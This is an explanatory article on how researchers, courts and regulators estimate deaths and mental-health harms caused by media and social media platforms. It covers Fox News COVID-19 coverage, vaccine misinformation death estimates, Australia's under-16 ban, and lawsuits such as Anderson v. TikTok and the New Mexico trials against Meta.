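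Studies of internet outages have the same problem as studies of broadband. People who lose their connection lose messaging apps and news sites as well as Facebook, and they might have used any of these to organize an attack. Outages that affect only Facebook provide cleaner evidence, but that evidence is still about the whole platform rather than its ranking.

Müller and Schwarz later studied Twitter in the United States. According to Bursztyn and colleagues' description of the study, anti-Muslim hate crimes rose in counties with many Twitter users, but only after Donald Trump's presidential campaign began. If the site's ranking alone had been responsible, the rise should have begun before the campaign. The effect seems more likely to have depended on who was posting and what they posted about.

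### Two Fox News shows and COVID-19 deaths

The closest natural experiment with deaths as its outcome concerns television. *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight*, the two most popular cable news shows in the United States, aired one after the other on Fox News and covered similar subjects in similar ways until early 2020. Carlson began warning viewers about COVID-19 in late January, while Sean Hannity mostly ignored or played down the virus until March. By mid-March, the two shows were covering it in much the same way.

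In *Opinions as Facts*, Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2022) asked whether more people died in places where viewers preferred *Hannity*. They first surveyed 1,045 Fox News viewers aged 55 or over. *Hannity* viewers had started taking precautions, such as washing their hands more often and avoiding large events, four to five days later than viewers of other Fox shows, while Tucker Carlson's viewers had started three to four days earlier. The gap of about a week between the two audiences matters at the start of an epidemic, when infections can double within days.

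But people choose what to watch, and those who didn't want to worry about the virus may have preferred *Hannity*. The researchers therefore needed something unrelated to the virus that affected which show people watched, and they used the time of day.

Many people turn on the television at a regular hour and watch whatever is on. The earlier draft of the study, *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2020), explains this most clearly, using the time of sunset. Television viewing peaked about two and a half hours after dark. On February 1, 2020, the sun set at 5:15 p.m. in New York and at 6:05 p.m. in Louisville, Kentucky, in the same time zone. *Tucker Carlson Tonight* started at 8 p.m. in both cities and *Hannity* at 9 p.m. In New York, Carlson's show began close to the peak and *Hannity* well after it. In Louisville, *Hannity* began slightly closer to the peak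 than Carlson's show did. Louisville's location therefore happened to give *Hannity* a relatively larger potential audience there.

The time of day matters more where Fox News is popular. If an additional 10 percent of households have the television on at *Hannity*'s hour, about 1 percent of households join the show's audience where Fox has a 10 percent share of viewers, and about 3 percent do where it has a 30 percent share. The instrument is the share of televisions that are on at *Hannity*'s hour multiplied by Fox's local share. The researchers also adjusted for each share separately, so neither a county's liking for Fox nor its viewing hours could produce the result alone. The 2022 version measures viewing of other channels at *Hannity*'s hour directly instead of predicting it from the sunset.

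With this instrument, a one-standard-deviation increase in viewing of *Hannity* relative to Carlson's show raised COVID-19 deaths by 26 percent as of March 28, 2020, by 38 percent as of April 4 and by 33 percent as of April 11. The last estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. The difference in coverage peaked in mid-February, followed about two weeks later by the difference in viewers' precautions, and then by the differences in cases and finally deaths. A fixed difference between the two audiences, such as poorer health, would be unlikely to produce that sequence.

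The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. A simpler analysis, which adjusts for county characteristics but does not use the instrument, gives only 4 percent more deaths as of March 28 and 9 percent as of April 11. Bursztyn and colleagues consider these figures a plausible minimum. They suggest that errors in the viewing data may have lowered the simpler estimates, and that the instrument gives more weight to counties with older populations, where the virus did more damage. But a sixfold gap between the two estimates could also mean that the instrument is flawed.

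The exclusion restriction is the assumption most open to doubt. People whose habits lead them to *Hannity* may also watch more or less of Fox's other evening shows, which covered the virus too. In that case, the estimated effect of the difference between the two shows would also include the effects of the others. The researchers acknowledge this and also present a version of the analysis covering all of Fox's evening shows.

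The percentages also can't be multiplied by the national death toll to calculate how many deaths *Hannity* caused. Because many counties had no deaths yet, the researchers analyzed the logarithm of one plus the number of deaths. In a county with one death, a 26 percent increase in one plus the number of deaths means about half an additional death (2 × 0.26 = 0.52), or 52 percent more. In a county with 100 deaths, it means about 26 additional deaths, or 26 percent more.

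Such a calculation would also misread the comparison, which is between the two shows. The results would look the same if Carlson's early warnings saved lives and *Hannity* had no effect. Deaths may also have come earlier without increasing in the long run. The 2020 draft followed the epidemic until June, and its later estimates were still positive but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

In the draft, Bursztyn and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to their results and estimated that only 10.6 percent of the additional deaths caused by the difference were among people whose viewing had changed. The rest were among people they infected, directly or through others. The model is rough, but it shows that comparing viewers with non-viewers could badly underestimate the harm.

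Everyone who turns on Fox News at 9 p.m. Eastern Time gets *Hannity*, whatever they watched the night before, so no recommendation system is involved. The study is strong evidence that what people see in the media can affect how many of them die within a couple of months, but it can't show whether a recommendation system's ranking has that effect. To test that, researchers would need an outside cause that gave some counties a different ranking from others, and personalized feeds have nothing like a broadcast schedule to provide one.

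### Removing posts

A new rule on a platform can also serve as a natural experiment, but only if it changes what people see. Facebook's removal of some anti-vaccine posts, for example, did not reduce overall engagement with such content. A later rise in vaccination rates would therefore have been hard to credit to the removals, and unchanged rates would not have shown that the posts were harmless. An instrumental-variable estimate would be meaningless here because it would involve dividing by a difference in exposure close to zero.

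The removals may have reduced the number of people who came across such posts by accident, while committed opponents of vaccination commented more on those that remained. Checking this would require view counts, because engagement doesn't measure how many people saw a post.

A German law that requires large social media companies to remove hateful posts had clearer results. Research by Jiménez Durán and others, cited in Bursztyn and colleagues' study of VK, found that the law made posts less toxic and reduced hate crimes. Because both the posts and the crimes changed, this is better evidence that the content mattered. But the research measured the effect of removing posts, and ranking the same posts lower might have a different effect.

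### Australia's minimum age of 16

Since December 10, 2025, Australian law has required the largest social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. In principle, this is an excellent natural experiment because the law affects a 15-year-old but not a 16-year-old in the same school, but it has changed much less than its supporters hoped.

The official evaluation surveyed children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again about three months later. According to the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing.

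That result is weak evidence about whether social media harms children, because only about one child in ten lost all their accounts. Suppose losing them improves a child's mood by 0.06 SD, about the same as the gain for adults who left Facebook before the 2020 election. The average gain across all children would be 0.06 × 0.103 = 0.006 SD, far too small to detect in a follow-up of around 1,000 parents and children. The survey also has no unaffected comparison group, so any change could be due to the time of year or the children getting older.

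Some children also moved to other services, using messaging apps and online games more often. A few more had started using Reddit, which the law also covers. The share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent. If a child in distress is more likely to hide what they are watching, the law could make some cases harder to notice, though the survey did not measure this.

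Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. After three months, more than 85 percent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16. The rise in the oldest group suggests that use by 14- and 15-year-olds might also have risen without the law, so the law may have reduced their use by more than the slight fall observed. But use among older teenagers may have been following a different trend anyway, which would violate the parallel trends assumption.

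A July 2026 survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 found little more effect. Although 57 had lost an account, 105 had kept or created at least one. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small and the surveys are more than two years apart, but the result matches those of the larger studies.

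The official evaluation will continue until late 2027 and will also use smartphone tracking and administrative records. Even if the records include deaths, the law would have to work far better before anyone could detect an effect on suicide. Suppose that 40 children in the age group die by suicide in a typical year (an invented figure). If losing their accounts halved the risk for the one child in ten who lost them, the law would prevent about two deaths a year, while chance could easily move the total up or down by a dozen.

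Better evidence may come from other countries. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have moved toward similar laws, and if these take effect on different dates, researchers could compare countries the way Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges. They would still be measuring the effect of having an account, whether or not its feed is ranked.

### Changes to the ranking itself

A natural experiment can isolate the effect of ranking only if the event changes the ranking itself. Facebook's emergency changes around the 2020 election are an example with a known date, but Bagchi and colleagues used them to study how much untrustworthy news users viewed, not illness or deaths.

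Extending such a study to health would be difficult, because a company usually changes its ranking for a whole country at once and leaves no unaffected group. Researchers could compare counties where many people use the platform with counties where fewer do, much as Müller and Schwarz compared German towns, but the difference in outcomes would be small. Suppose a new ranking raises the vaccination rate among users by 1 percentage point, and 80 percent of adults use the platform in one group of counties and 60 percent in another. The vaccination rate would then rise by 0.8 points in the first group and 0.6 in the second, a difference of 0.2 points that a few new clinics could also produce.

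## Why researchers disagree about the size of the harm

Published estimates of the deaths from missed COVID-19 vaccinations range from 8 to about 319,000. Much of this variation comes from differences in the questions studied rather than from scientific dispute.

| Study | What it estimates | Compared with | Platform | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Effect of missed vaccination, for any reason | Every US adult vaccinated | None | January 2021 to April 2022 | 319,000 |
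| Higgins and colleagues | Effect of vaccine misinformation | US without the misinformation | All sources | 2021 | 45,000 |
| Council of Canadian Academies | Effect of believing COVID-19 is a hoax or exaggerated | Canada without the belief | All sources | March to November 2021 | 2,800 |
| Allen, Watts and Rand | Effect of unflagged vaccine-skeptical links | Same site without the links | Facebook (US) | January to March 2021 | No estimate (3 million lost vaccinations) |
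| Bollenbacher and colleagues | Effect of anti-vaccine tweets | Same site without the tweets | Twitter (US) | February to August 2021 | 8 |

None of the five studies compares one ranking with another, so researchers' disagreements about these numbers are not yet about how much harm recommendation systems cause.

The choice of scale can also reverse a comparison between countries. The American toll of 45,000 is about 136 deaths per million people and the Canadian toll about 74, so misinformation looks nearly twice as deadly in the United States. But the Canadian toll is larger as a share of deaths. It is 35 percent of the deaths in its model, while the American toll is about 7 percent of the 641,305 deaths that Zhong and colleagues counted over a slightly longer period. Many of those Americans died in early 2021, before they could have got a vaccine even if they had wanted one.

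### One death rate for Facebook and Twitter

The Facebook and Twitter estimates can go on a common scale, using Bollenbacher and colleagues' figures of 57 deaths per 100,000 unvaccinated people, 94 percent of them preventable by vaccination:

deaths = lost vaccinations × 57 / 100,000 × 0.94

Only the 8 deaths in the last row of this table are a published estimate. The other tolls are illustrations.

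| Estimate | Lost vaccinations | Deaths, February to August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged skeptical links on Facebook | 3 million | 1,600 |
| Anti-vaccine tweets, if their effect is permanent | 980,000 | 525 |
| Flagged misinformation on Facebook | 65,000 | 35 |
| Anti-vaccine tweets, next-day effect only | 14,086 | 8 |

A longer period would raise all four tolls, because people still unvaccinated in August 2021 faced the Delta wave that autumn and the Omicron wave that winter. If the following six months were equally dangerous, each toll would double and the ratios between them would stay the same.

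The death rate is also an average over unvaccinated people of all ages. The Canadian model implies 119 deaths for every 100,000 additional vaccinations, compared with 54 here, partly because the oldest people are vaccinated earlier in that model and it runs into the autumn. The estimated death toll can therefore easily change by a factor of two depending on who misses a dose and when.

The Facebook estimate of 3 million is 213 times the Twitter estimate of 14,086, mostly because the Facebook estimate assumes a lasting effect and the Twitter estimate includes only the next day's vaccinations. If the effect of the tweets is also permanent, the Facebook estimate is only three times as large, which Facebook's larger audience could explain. This closer agreement is mildly encouraging because the two teams used very different data. But both figures may be too high when the effects are assumed to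 be permanent, because people change their minds back.

The definition of harmful content matters nearly as much. Counting only links that fact-checkers flagged cuts the Facebook toll from 1,600 to 35. The Twitter study counted a post as anti-vaccine if it expressed the belief that safe, effective vaccines are bad, ineffective, not really vaccines, or harmful "without specific evidence". A tweet that only repeated the *Chicago Tribune*'s headline about the doctor who died might not have counted, although that was the most influential skeptical headline in the Facebook study.

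### How much false content people see

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argue that public debate exaggerates how much false and extremist content people see, how much algorithms contribute to that exposure, and how well researchers have established its effects. They object that people quote view counts without saying how much else users saw. For example, posts by Russian trolls reached up to 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but made up 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in the news feed. Americans guess that 65 percent of the news they see on social media is misinformation, while untrustworthy websites accounted for 5.9 percent of visits to news sites around the 2016 election.

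These small shares are weak evidence about how many people died, because a post's share of views depends on how much else people scroll past, which has nothing to do with how many of them the post puts off a vaccine. The 20 most-viewed Facebook posts in the United States in early 2023 had 776.3 million views, or 0.04 percent of the total, which implies roughly 1.9 trillion views that quarter. Against a total of that size, the *Tribune* story's 54.9 million views come to about 0.003 percent, less than the Russian trolls' share, even though the story reached more than a fifth of Facebook's US users, according to Walsh.

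Duncan Watts co-wrote both the Budak review and the Facebook study, and their findings are easy to reconcile. Misleading stories from ordinary newspapers are common even though content that fact-checkers flag as false is rare. Jennifer Allen and David Rand, his co-authors on the Facebook study, write in Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’* that the debate "largely hinges on definitions".

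In *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (2024), Ecker, Tay and colleagues reply to the skeptics that misinformation is not negligible under a "reasonably inclusive" definition, and that it affects important beliefs and behaviors. Van der Linden and colleagues use such a definition in the American Psychological Association's consensus statement. They count anything "demonstrably false or otherwise misleading" as misinformation, and give the *Tribune* headline as an example.

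However, a broad definition makes the counterfactual harder to state. Taking down the *Tribune* story would have removed both the misleading headline and accurate news of a death that health officials were investigating. A better headline would have kept the news, but the Facebook study does not estimate how many more people would have been vaccinated with that change alone.

Much false content also does little or no harm. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) assessed 112 false items and found that 66 had little or no potential to cause specific harm. Of those 66, 24 were believed by too few people to matter, 19 were about trivial subjects, and 17 were only narrowly inaccurate. Some of the other items could have done serious harm, so multiplying a count of false posts by an average effect could give almost any answer.

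### Small averages and heavy exposure

A few people see most of the problematic content. Budak and colleagues cite a study in which less than 1 percent of Americans consumed 85 percent of the vaccine-skeptical content between 2016 and 2019. If that group was exactly 1 percent, its average member saw about 560 times as much as the average person outside it (85 / 1 compared with 15 / 99).

The harm could still be substantial. One percent of Americans is about 3.3 million people, slightly more than the 3 million lost vaccinations in the Facebook estimate. If skeptical content had led all of them to refuse a COVID-19 vaccine they would otherwise have taken, the common death rate would give nearly 1,800 deaths in six months.

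Budak and colleagues think that most heavy viewers sought the content out. If so, many would have refused the vaccine anyway. Tay and colleagues answer that misinformation can still do damage when it only strengthens an existing attitude. But this adds to a death toll only if the person might otherwise have changed their mind, since someone who would never have accepted the vaccine is unprotected either way.

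The two camps are closer on this point than the titles of their papers suggest. Budak and colleagues object to claims about mass persuasion, but they want platforms to be held accountable for false and extreme content among its heaviest consumers, where they think the risk of real harm is greatest.

Tay and colleagues also argue that most experiments miss effects that build up over time and spread between people. Several posts can contribute to the same story, which then reaches people who never saw any of the posts.

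Infection spreads the harm to other people. In the study of two Fox News shows, only about a tenth of the additional deaths were among people whose own viewing had changed. At that ratio, 1,600 deaths among Facebook users who missed a vaccine would mean about 15,000 deaths in total. Infection probably multiplied deaths much less in 2021, when many people had some immunity, but we can't assume it added none.

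### Symptom or cause

Altay and Mercier (2026) are more skeptical than Budak and colleagues. In *Misinformation is a symptom*, they agree that misinformation shapes which false claims people believe, such as that vaccines cause autism. But they think mistrust and polarization lead people both to accept such claims and to refuse vaccines. If so, deleting every false post would leave roughly as many people unvaccinated, though they would give different reasons.

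Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) reply in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* that the influence goes in both directions. False claims can deepen the mistrust that makes people receptive to more of them, so an estimate of the total harm has to include that indirect effect.

Some evidence suggests that false beliefs influence health behavior, and some suggests that behavior influences beliefs. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a study in Italy in which news coverage of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine reduced childhood immunization. They also cite a meta-analysis in which people's behavior during the pandemic predicted their later belief in conspiracy theories. Neither study measured what share of vaccine refusals would disappear without the false claims, which researchers need to know to estimate deaths.

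Budak and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure the total effect of social media, or of television, on society. They point out that people opposed vaccines for centuries before Facebook, and that France had street protests long before the "yellow vests" organized on it. Neither movement needed a platform to exist, but platforms may still have made them larger. Researchers can answer some narrower questions, though even these are difficult. Nobody has measured the total effect of television, for example, but Bursztyn and colleagues did estimate the effect of watching one show rather than another.

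### Teenagers' mental health

Psychologists also disagree about how much smartphones and social media harm teenagers. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Jonathan Haidt blames them for the rise in teenage depression, anxiety and self-harm since the early 2010s, especially among girls. Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in *Nature*, replied that most studies find little or no association between social media use and poor mental health, and that some of the association arises because young people who are already struggling use the platforms differently. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being.

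Haidt objects that such figures combine social media with television and other screens, and boys with girls, even though the association is stronger for girls who use social media heavily. He also argues that the harm is partly collective, so an experiment on individuals can miss the benefit of everyone leaving together. The study of Facebook's arrival at US colleges, where whole campuses joined, gives this some support. It found a somewhat larger effect (0.085 standard deviations) than the experiment that paid individuals to leave Facebook (0.060), but the difference is well within the margin of error.

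A platform can cause many deaths even if its average effect is tiny. Suppose that 20 million teenagers use a platform and it has no effect on 98 percent of them. Without it, the other 400,000 would have 50 suicides per 100,000 a year, or 200 deaths. If the platform doubles their risk, it causes 200 additional deaths a year. If it also lowers this group's mood by half a standard deviation, the average across all 20 million falls by only 0.01 standard deviations, too little for the experiments on X or Facebook to detect. But those experiments would give the same result if the platform had caused no deaths, so a small average effect can't show whether Haidt or Odgers is right about the most vulnerable teenagers.

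Newer reviews increasingly separate these groups but have not settled the causal question. In a 2025 consensus statement led by the behavioral scientist Valerio Capraro, more than 120 researchers assessed 26 claims about smartphones, social media and adolescents. They largely agreed that heavy use is associated with problems such as poor attention, and that the evidence for age limits and school phone bans was still preliminary.

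Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University who has worked with suicidal teenagers in hospital, thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop using social media even though it seriously impairs their lives, but the wrong word for the vast majority. She gave this view in a 2026 assessment written with the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, which Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes at length. Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt piece, uses her view to argue against bans and broad lawsuits, while Nesi says that using the word precisely strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable. Her view is a clinician's judgment rather than a measurement, and it doesn't specify how many people are in the small group.

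### Whether people would have found it elsewhere

A toll for one platform should exclude harm that would have happened anyway because people would have found the same content elsewhere. Budak and colleagues give the example of Parler, a social network popular with the far right, which went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Its closure had no discernible effect on how much fringe content people consumed, because they moved to similar sites.

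In research on far-right YouTube videos, 41 percent of views followed a link from outside YouTube and 36 percent came directly after another video on the site. Recommendations could therefore have led directly to as many as roughly 36 percent of the views, a sizable share. A separate study found that only 0.4 percent of recommendations led to videos from extremist channels, but that figure averages over recommendations to everyone, including people who never watch political videos.

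Parler's users had already sought out a fringe site, so they are a poor guide to how most people behave. Hardly anyone who scrolled past the *Tribune* headline would have gone looking for it, though some might have heard about the doctor on television. Suppose that half of the 1,600 deaths were among committed skeptics and half among casual readers. If nine in ten of the skeptics and one in ten of the casual readers would have found similar stories elsewhere and refused anyway, 800 deaths would be attributable to Facebook, 80 among the skeptics and 720 among the casual readers.

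Substitution also helps explain why the belief-based estimates are so large. The Canadian model removes the belief itself, so nobody in it can pick the belief up again from a relative or another website. Removing posts from one platform doesn't prevent that, and moving them down a feed doesn't even remove them from the platform.

### Subtracting the benefits

All of these tolls for Facebook are gross figures, which don't subtract the deaths that other content on the site prevented. If reassuring links led to 2 million additional vaccinations, the net loss would be 1 million vaccinations, and the net toll would be about 540 deaths instead of 1,600. If they led to 4 million, Facebook's vaccine links would have saved about 540 lives overall.

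The evidence on benefits is as patchy as the evidence on harm. Doctors' holiday videos on Facebook reduced infections, but later campaigns to raise vaccination rates mostly failed. For teenagers, the benefits are often company and support. Techdirt mentions reports that Australia's age limit has isolated children with disabilities. If those children lose support while others avoid harmful videos, the law's average effect could be close to zero even though it hurt one group and helped the other.

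Which figure to use depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether a country would be better off without Facebook needs the net toll, but a company deciding whether to demote a kind of post needs the gross toll of those posts, because it can demote them and still keep the helpful ones.

### Company money and company data

Researchers on several sides of these disputes have worked with or for technology companies. Brendan Nyhan and Emily Thorson, two of Budak's co-authors, had worked on the 2020 election experiments with Meta, and a third, David Rothschild, works at Microsoft. Meta employees or contractors helped write the study of 819 health advertising experiments. These connections don't show that anyone distorted a result. Meta has an interest in findings that its feeds do little harm, but it also sells advertising on the promise that posts in a feed change what people do.

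Researchers who are independent of the companies can also get estimates wrong. Bollenbacher and colleagues, who were funded by the Knight Foundation and Craig Newmark Philanthropies, had to cut their first estimate by a factor of 53.

Control of the data probably matters more than funding. Platforms rarely publish how many people saw a post, so researchers often use likes and shares instead, which can overstate or understate exposure. Budak and colleagues cite a US study of Facebook in which fake news sites received 7.0 percent of clicks on links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5 percent of clicks in representative data. Anyone relying on the public figures would have overestimated these sites' share of clicks nearly threefold. Missing data can also hide harm, because outsiders can't easily see what people view inside mobile apps, and the small groups with the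 heaviest exposure hardly show up in ordinary samples.

The gaps are worse outside the United States and Western Europe. In 2020, Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labeling and removing false or misleading content, and only 13 percent of that time went to content from outside the United States. As of 2021, the site was available in 110 languages but had people reviewing posts in 70. Budak and colleagues are skeptical about harm in rich countries but expect people elsewhere to see more false and extremist content. The estimates in the first table all come from the United States and Canada.

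## What courts, coroners and regulators require as proof

A judge or jury has to decide a case on the evidence the two sides present, even if researchers still disagree. The law may not require them to determine how many people a platform harmed.

Lawyers distinguish general causation, which means that an exposure can cause a certain kind of harm, from specific causation, which means that it did so in the case at hand. An experiment in which people feel less depressed after leaving Facebook is evidence of general causation, but it can't show why one teenager became depressed in the year her parents separated. To decide that, a court would look at her medical records, her messages and what the app had shown her. In most civil cases, the person suing has to prove both kinds of causation on the balance of probabilities, which means that each is more likely than not.

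### Turning a risk ratio into a probability

Depression caused by social media looks much like any other depression. Where an illness carries no mark of its cause, some courts have used population statistics to decide specific causation. If exposed people have RR times the risk of unexposed people, the excess share of their cases is:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

With a risk ratio of 1.2, 12 exposed people die for every 10 who would have died without the exposure. Two of the 12 deaths are excess, so the formula gives 17 percent.

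| Risk ratio | Probability of causation |
|---|---|
| 1.08 | 7% |
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |

Any ratio above 2 makes the exposure "more likely than not" the cause. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a US appeals court required families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects to show that it had more than doubled the risk. Most measured effects of social media are much smaller. If Facebook's arrival at US colleges raised the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 percent, the ratio is the 1.08 shown in the table.

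Doubling is a crude rule for compensation. Suppose 1,200 users of a platform die and the risk ratio is 1.2. The platform caused 200 of the deaths by the formula, but all 1,200 families would lose in court. With a ratio of 2.1, every family would win, although 48 percent of the deaths would have happened anyway.

### Why epidemiologists object to the formula

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland criticized this use of the risk ratio in a 1999 article, calling it "a methodologic error that has become a social problem". His main point was that the formula counts excess cases, which are not the same as cases caused by the exposure.

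Suppose that 10 people in a group would die in a year without a ranking, and 12 die with it. If the ranking also prevented 5 deaths by leading some people to a helpline, it must have caused 7 (10 − 5 + 7 = 12). The probability that it caused any one of the 12 deaths is then 58 percent, but the formula still gives 17 percent. An exposure can also cause a death in March that would otherwise have happened in December, which leaves the annual count unchanged.

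The ratio is also an average over people who may differ greatly. If a feed triples the risk for one user in ten and doesn't change it for the others, the average ratio is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, the same as before. But the probability of causation is 67 percent for a vulnerable user who dies and zero for anyone else, so the 17 percent calculated from the average ratio is wrong for every user.

These objections mean that a ratio below 2 doesn't prove a claim false, but they don't make weak evidence stronger. If the ratio of 1.2 arises only because unhappy people use the platform more, the platform caused none of the deaths.

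British judges have also been wary of the formula. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court heard the case of a woman who had died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Asbestos at her workplace had raised her risk by 18 percent, which implies a 15 percent probability of causation. Her family won anyway, because English law makes an exception for mesothelioma, requiring only a material increase in risk. Someone suing over depression can't rely on that exception.

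### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

A coroner in England and Wales establishes how a person died but can't decide whether anyone is legally liable. To include something as a cause, the coroner must find that it more likely than not made more than a minimal contribution to the death.

Molly Russell died in November 2017. In September 2022, the coroner Andrew Walker concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that the content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way" and that algorithms had supplied some material that she had not asked for, at times producing binges of images, videos and text.

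Walker had much better evidence of exposure than any population study can offer. In her last six months, Molly had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts, of which 2,100 (13 percent) were about suicide, self-harm or depression. Walker also saw many of the posts. A child psychiatrist told the inquest that he had slept badly for weeks after viewing them. A Meta executive argued that most of the posts were safe for teenagers, partly because people may share them as a cry for help. Pinterest's witness accepted that its site had not been safe when Molly used it.

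Walker could find that the content had contributed to Molly's death without having to establish that she would have lived if Instagram had ranked her feed by time. She was already depressed, and the posts she saved reflect what she looked for as well as what Instagram recommended. His conclusion therefore neither shows nor rules out that hers was an attributable death in the epidemiologists' sense.

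### Whether a recommendation is the platform's own speech

In the United States, many claims fail before anyone examines causation. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Website operators have argued that recommending those posts is a way of publishing them.

Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, died after TikTok's "For You" feed showed her a video of a dangerous challenge. A trial judge dismissed her mother's lawsuit, citing Section 230, but the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit revived it in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). The court reasoned that the algorithm's choice of videos was TikTok's own expressive activity, which Section 230 does not protect. It added that its decision might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching.

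The court didn't decide whether TikTok caused her death. But specific causation is easier to argue in a case like this than in one about a refused vaccine, because the alleged chain is short (a child sees a video and copies it) and the company's logs can show whether the feed delivered that video.

Other courts have shielded platforms from liability for their recommendations. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor killed in the 2015 shooting at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina, argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalize the gunman. The Fourth Circuit appeals court held that Section 230 barred her claims, because arranging other people's posts is part of a publisher's work even when software does it. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal that October, which left the two circuits in disagreement. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a divided New York appeals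 court likewise dismissed claims over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo.

The New York judges also noted that Section 230 protects a company if a recommendation is somebody else's speech, but that plaintiffs who call it the company's own speech may face a First Amendment defense instead. The Third Circuit had relied on a Supreme Court case that treated some content moderation as protected expression, so TikTok could later use the Third Circuit's reasoning to defend itself in the same dispute.

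Lawyers have responded by suing over design, arguing that infinite scrolling, notifications and engagement-based ranking are dangerous whatever the posts contain. This may get a case past Section 230, but it also changes the evidence they need. An estimate of the harm from false vaccine posts, for example, does little to prove that a scrolling feature is harmful.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The first such lawsuit to reach a verdict concerned a 20-year-old woman who said that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. In March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that jurors also found that each company's negligence was "a substantial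 factor" in causing her harm.

California's standard jury instructions describe a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but need not be the only cause. This test is close to the coroner's, and jurors can apply it without calculating a risk ratio. Good Morning America reported that ten of the twelve jurors sided with the woman on every question, one more than California requires for a verdict.

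The companies owe $6 million in total. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) lists $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. The jury assigned 70 percent of the responsibility for the damages to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. Those percentages divide the damages between the two companies and don't measure how much of the woman's illness each one caused.

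In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict against Meta and Google (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies had appealed by mid-July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

The verdict shows that a jury can find specific causation from one woman's history and expert testimony, even though researchers still disagree about the average effect. It doesn't establish general causation for other people.

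### New Mexico's two trials

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking New Mexico's consumer protection law. According to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued that August, the judge asked the jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The jury counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each.

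The causal question was therefore whether missing information led teenagers to use an app. The jury could have reached the same total even if the app had made none of them ill.

In May, the judge heard the second part of the case without a jury. New Mexico argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public. Courts had previously applied the idea to contaminated groundwater and smoke from a junkyard. Meta compared the case to one against a polluting factory, arguing that a court may stop the pollution but not close the factory. The judge adopted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution.

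### The expert evidence in New Mexico

The state's main statistical witness was Zachary Ward, whom the judge admitted as an expert in computational decision science and health science. Ward analyzed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students, adjusted for the confounding factors it recorded, and reviewed published studies. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21 percent of those with a mental health concern.

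He also gave shares for particular problems. Running Levin's formula backward converts each share into a probability of causation for one exposed teenager, but the result depends on who counts as exposed. The US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory, which the judge cited, reported that up to 95 percent of teenagers used social media and that more than a third said they used it "almost constantly". The last two columns are illustrations and were not part of Ward's testimony.

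| Problem | Share due to social media (Ward) | Probability for one teenager if 95% are exposed | If one third are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of depression | 26% | 27% | 51% |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 20% | 21% | 43% |
| Less than 8 hours' sleep | 15% | 16% | 35% |
| A risk factor for suicide | 22% | 23% | 46% |
| Disordered eating (middle school) | 40% | 41% | 67% |

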